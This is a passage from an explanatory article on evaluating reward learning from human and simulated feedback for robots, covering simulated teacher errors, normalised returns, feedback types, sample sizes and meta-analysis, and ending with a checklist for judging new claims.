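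The Mistake teacher is wrong equally often on easy and hard questions, while the Stochastic teacher is wrong mostly when the returns are close. The Stochastic teacher's error rate therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. With β = 1, it answers correctly 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 point. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the same pair differs by 10 points, and the teacher is almost never wrong. Two studies that both use β = 1 may thus have teachers of very different reliability.

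Lee and colleagues used these teachers to compare PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. To make the comparison fair, they gave both methods the same kind of exploration before the first question and the same way of choosing questions, and they tuned each algorithm separately for each task. PEBBLE did better in most cases, with the largest gains on the arm tasks.

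Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. On the four-legged walker, teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. The number of queries needed with a perfect teacher is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a person would have to give.

A person may also be short-sighted, careless and undecided all at once, and changing one setting at a time does not test that combination. The settings cover only choices, whereas a program that simulates phrases must also decide which quality to mention and how to word it. If one study's teacher picks the wrong clip 10% of the time and another's mentions a minor fault 10% of the time, the matching rates do not obviously make the two equally reliable.

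### Normalised returns

Rewards have different scales on different tasks, so Lee and colleagues divide by the result of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward:

normalised return = average return when learning from preferences / average return when learning from the true reward

If a robot that learns from preferences earns 400 points and the reference run earns 500, the normalised return is 400/500, or 0.80. The arm tasks use success rates instead.

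If another team trains the reference run too briefly or with badly chosen settings, that run might earn only 320 points. The same 400 points would then give a normalised return of 1.25, and the method would appear to beat training on the true reward even though the robot has not improved. A return above 1 can also be genuine, because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one, so the reference run's score is worth checking before drawing a conclusion.

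Dividing each method's return by its own reference return can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A gets a return of 450 using a learning algorithm that gets 500 when trained on the true reward, and method B gets 380 using one that gets 400. Their normalised returns are 0.90 and 0.95, so B looks better even though A's robot has the higher return.

The formula also assumes that zero means no achievement. If a robot that moves at random scores 300, a robot that scores 400 has covered only half the distance from random movement to the reference score of 500, even though its normalised return is 0.80. Negative returns are a bigger problem because they can reverse the ranking. On Reacher, Kompatscher and colleagues' two methods scored −280 and −202. If the reference run scored −100, their normalised returns would be 2.8 and 2.0, and the worse method would rank first.

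### How people differ from the programs

Simulated teachers usually follow a fixed rule, whatever the robot has done before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether people do the same when they correct a robot by hand. Each of 60 people supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm at any time to guide it elsewhere.

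The researchers programmed the arm to head for the right hole in 25% of attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. They also varied how easily people could guess the arm's goal from its motion. The robot followed a script and everyone received the full payment, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

Wang and colleagues found that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and were more prone to give unnecessary ones to the better robot. They had expected the opposite: that people would trust the better robot and so miss corrections it needed, and would give the worse robot corrections it didn't need. When the arm moved directly or made its goal clear early, people were also more sensitive to the better robot's faults.

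This matters for simulations because a robot usually starts out bad and improves. If people behave as they did in this study, the robot would miss some corrections it needs early on and receive some misleading ones later. A program that steps in at a fixed threshold would reproduce neither effect. The study does not show how much these effects would slow learning, since its robot did not learn. When researchers compare two learning methods, people may also give the better one different feedback because its robot performs better.

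Models of correction often include a trade-off between precision and physical effort, and the results did support this assumption. Participants who put in more effort corrected the arm more precisely, although the link was weaker in some conditions than in others.

The experiments by Kompatscher and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because both a program and ten experts trained the same simulated hopping robot.

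| Teacher | Ordinary pairs | Groups | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1,221 | 2,053 | 68% |
| Experts | 648 | 1,043 | 61% |

The percentages are close, but the experts' robots earned only about half as much reward. The simulated user supplied a set number of comparisons, while the experts worked for a set time. It also picked its groups using the true returns, which no person can see. With so few people and such varied results, the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

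There is less evidence about language feedback. Hirota and colleagues tested active selection with both simulated users and people, but the runs for people came from a much smaller set, so the weaker effect with people is not a reliable test of how well the simulated users represent them.

### Six kinds of feedback in one experiment

Many of these problems disappear if one team tests all the kinds of feedback on the same tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds this way in ten simulated environments: six for moving a body, one for a robot arm and three for highway driving. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert policies.

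| Kind of feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted clips into ten grades by their returns |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with the higher return, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Recorded an expert policy, which the reward then had to rank above random behaviour |
| Correction | Let an expert start from the same state as a clip, and kept the result if it was better |
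| Description | Grouped similar states and actions into clusters and gave each cluster its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Compared the average rewards of two clusters |

Each dataset had 10,000 clips of 50 steps or 10,000 clusters. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward function, then used it to train a policy. They repeated the process with five datasets and random seeds.

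Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, with exceptions such as a simulated swimmer, where demonstrations did best. Some kinds of feedback matched the expert policy in three environments, but results for the swimmer and the four-legged Ant fell well short of training on the true reward. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and Metz and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior.

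Metz and colleagues also added noise to the feedback. It harmed learning from descriptions less than learning from ratings or comparisons. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. They suspect that the noise kept the reward function from giving too much weight to pairs that hardly differed.

The descriptions in this experiment contained no words, so the result may not extend to sentences such as "nothing should pass over a hot pan", which are also descriptions. Each description paired a state and an action with a numerical reward. For the simulated HalfCheetah, the state and action together consist of 23 numbers. A person giving the same feedback would have to look at 23 joint positions, speeds and motor commands and judge that they deserved, say, 3.2 points. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from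 people.

Although the number of items is equal, the effort and information per item also differ greatly. At 4 seconds per answer, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. If a demonstration took 30 seconds, 10,000 of them would take 83 hours. A comparison provides at most one bit about 100 steps of behaviour, while a description provides a number for one small region. Ten thousand descriptions form a rough map of the true reward, so it is unsurprising that a robot can learn from them.

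The experiment also shows why reward accuracy in one study can't substitute for policy performance in another. Metz and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one, and found that this correlation was only weakly related to how well the resulting policy performed. The rewards for Ant correlated strongly with the true reward, but the policies were mediocre. For a simulated humanoid, the correlations were lower, yet some policies performed nearly as well as the expert.

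Averaging all six reward functions, with or without giving more weight to the more certain ones, matched the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah. For a two-legged walker, it was no better than the average single kind of feedback and sometimes worse.

### How many people, runs and tasks

People vary widely in how generously they rate a robot. A *paired design* accounts for this by having everyone try both methods and measuring the difference between each person's two ratings. Suppose three people rate the robot 2, 3 and 4 after using comparisons, and 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 after using phrases. The ratings for each method span 2 points, but every person's rating is 0.5 higher with phrases. If different people had tried each method, one generous rater could have hidden that difference.

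A simple check on paired results is to count how many people did better with each method. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, seven of the ten experts trained a better policy with groups. If the two tools were equally good, at least seven would do so by luck about 17% of the time. Nine of the ten produced more preferences with groups, which luck would explain only about 1% of the time. The study is therefore much better evidence that groups speed up labelling than that they produce better policies.

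When everyone uses both methods, the order can affect the result. Suppose ratings rise by 0.4 in the second session because people have got used to the robot. If everyone starts with comparisons, the average rating for phrases will be 0.4 points too high. If half the people start with each method, both averages rise by 0.2 and the difference between them stays the same. This works only if both methods benefit equally from coming second. If giving phrases teaches people what to look for in a video, but making comparisons teaches them nothing useful for giving phrases, the design will make comparisons look better than they are.

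Sometimes a paired design would cause more trouble than it avoids. Wang and colleagues assigned each person only one level of robot skill and one style of motion, which was sensible because someone who has just watched a bad robot may distrust the next one. However, this left only ten people in each combination.

With simulated teachers, researchers repeat the training with different random seeds. The fewer the repetitions, the less certain the average. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval around the average is roughly as follows:

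| Training runs | Interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 |
| 5 | ±1.2 |
| 10 | ±0.7 |

For HalfCheetah, the five policies trained on the simulated user's groups had an average reward of 1,269, with a standard deviation of 1,583. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −700 to 3,200, so the apparent 119% gain over ordinary pairs is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

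Repeated trials of a physical robot measure only how well one trained policy performs. If an arm succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Running 1,000 trials would narrow this range. To find out whether the training method works reliably, researchers would have to train the policy again. They would also need feedback from other people to find out whether the method works for other teachers.

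An ordinary average of results from several tasks can depend heavily on one lucky run. Lee and colleagues therefore use the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They calculate it over ten runs with rliable, an open-source library, and give 95% confidence intervals.

Suppose eight runs have normalised returns of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0. The ordinary average is 0.95, although only one run scored that high. The interquartile mean is 0.75, which is more typical, but it would still be 0.75 if the two worst runs had scored zero. Researchers should also show the worst results, because a buyer will want to know if one training run in four produces an arm that knocks over the pan. Lee and colleagues also publish the median, the ordinary average and the full learning curves.

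### What it would take to combine the studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. Suppose one study finds that phrases save 40% of a person's time, with a standard error of 20 points, and another finds that they save 10%, with a standard error of 5 points. The second study gets 16 times the weight of the first, so the combined estimate is about 12%.

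Comparing results from different studies requires a measure that every study reports. For the claim about language, a good measure would be the minutes of human time needed to reach a given quality of behaviour, using either phrases or comparisons. Each study would also have to report the uncertainty in the difference between the two times, and its analysis would have to include people whose robot never reached that quality. If the studies disagreed by more than chance could explain, combining their results into one figure would hide a real difference between tasks or users, and the analyst would have to look for its cause.

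The figures in the table at the start are not suitable for comparing results across studies, because only Yang and colleagues' study had people teach with both natural-language phrases and comparisons. Hirota and colleagues repeat the 23.9% and 11.3% from that study in their longer article, so an analyst might count the same ten people twice by mistake. Studies that found no advantage for a new method may also be missing, because researchers are less likely to publish them.

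A meta-analyst would also have to decide which studies belong together. The 2024 survey by Metz and colleagues could help. They started with 18 papers on natural-language feedback, added 22 on other kinds, and ended up covering 141 papers from 2008 to 2024. They aimed to classify feedback and identify what makes it good, and they list seven qualities to consider. Estimating how much faster one kind of feedback is than another is a separate task that requires experiments measuring the same thing.

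### Questions to ask about a new claim

1. Did language compete with comparisons, or with some other method?
2. What is the figure a percentage of, and does zero mean anything on that scale?
3. Does the count of feedback include labels that software derived, and does it leave out data from before the first query?
4. Did people teach the robot? If a program did, what mistakes did it make, and could it see things that a person could not?
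5. Did the baseline get the same tuning, and could it also choose its questions?
6. How many people took part, and how many times did the researchers train the robot from scratch?
7. Is the advantage still there after as many minutes as a user would actually spend?
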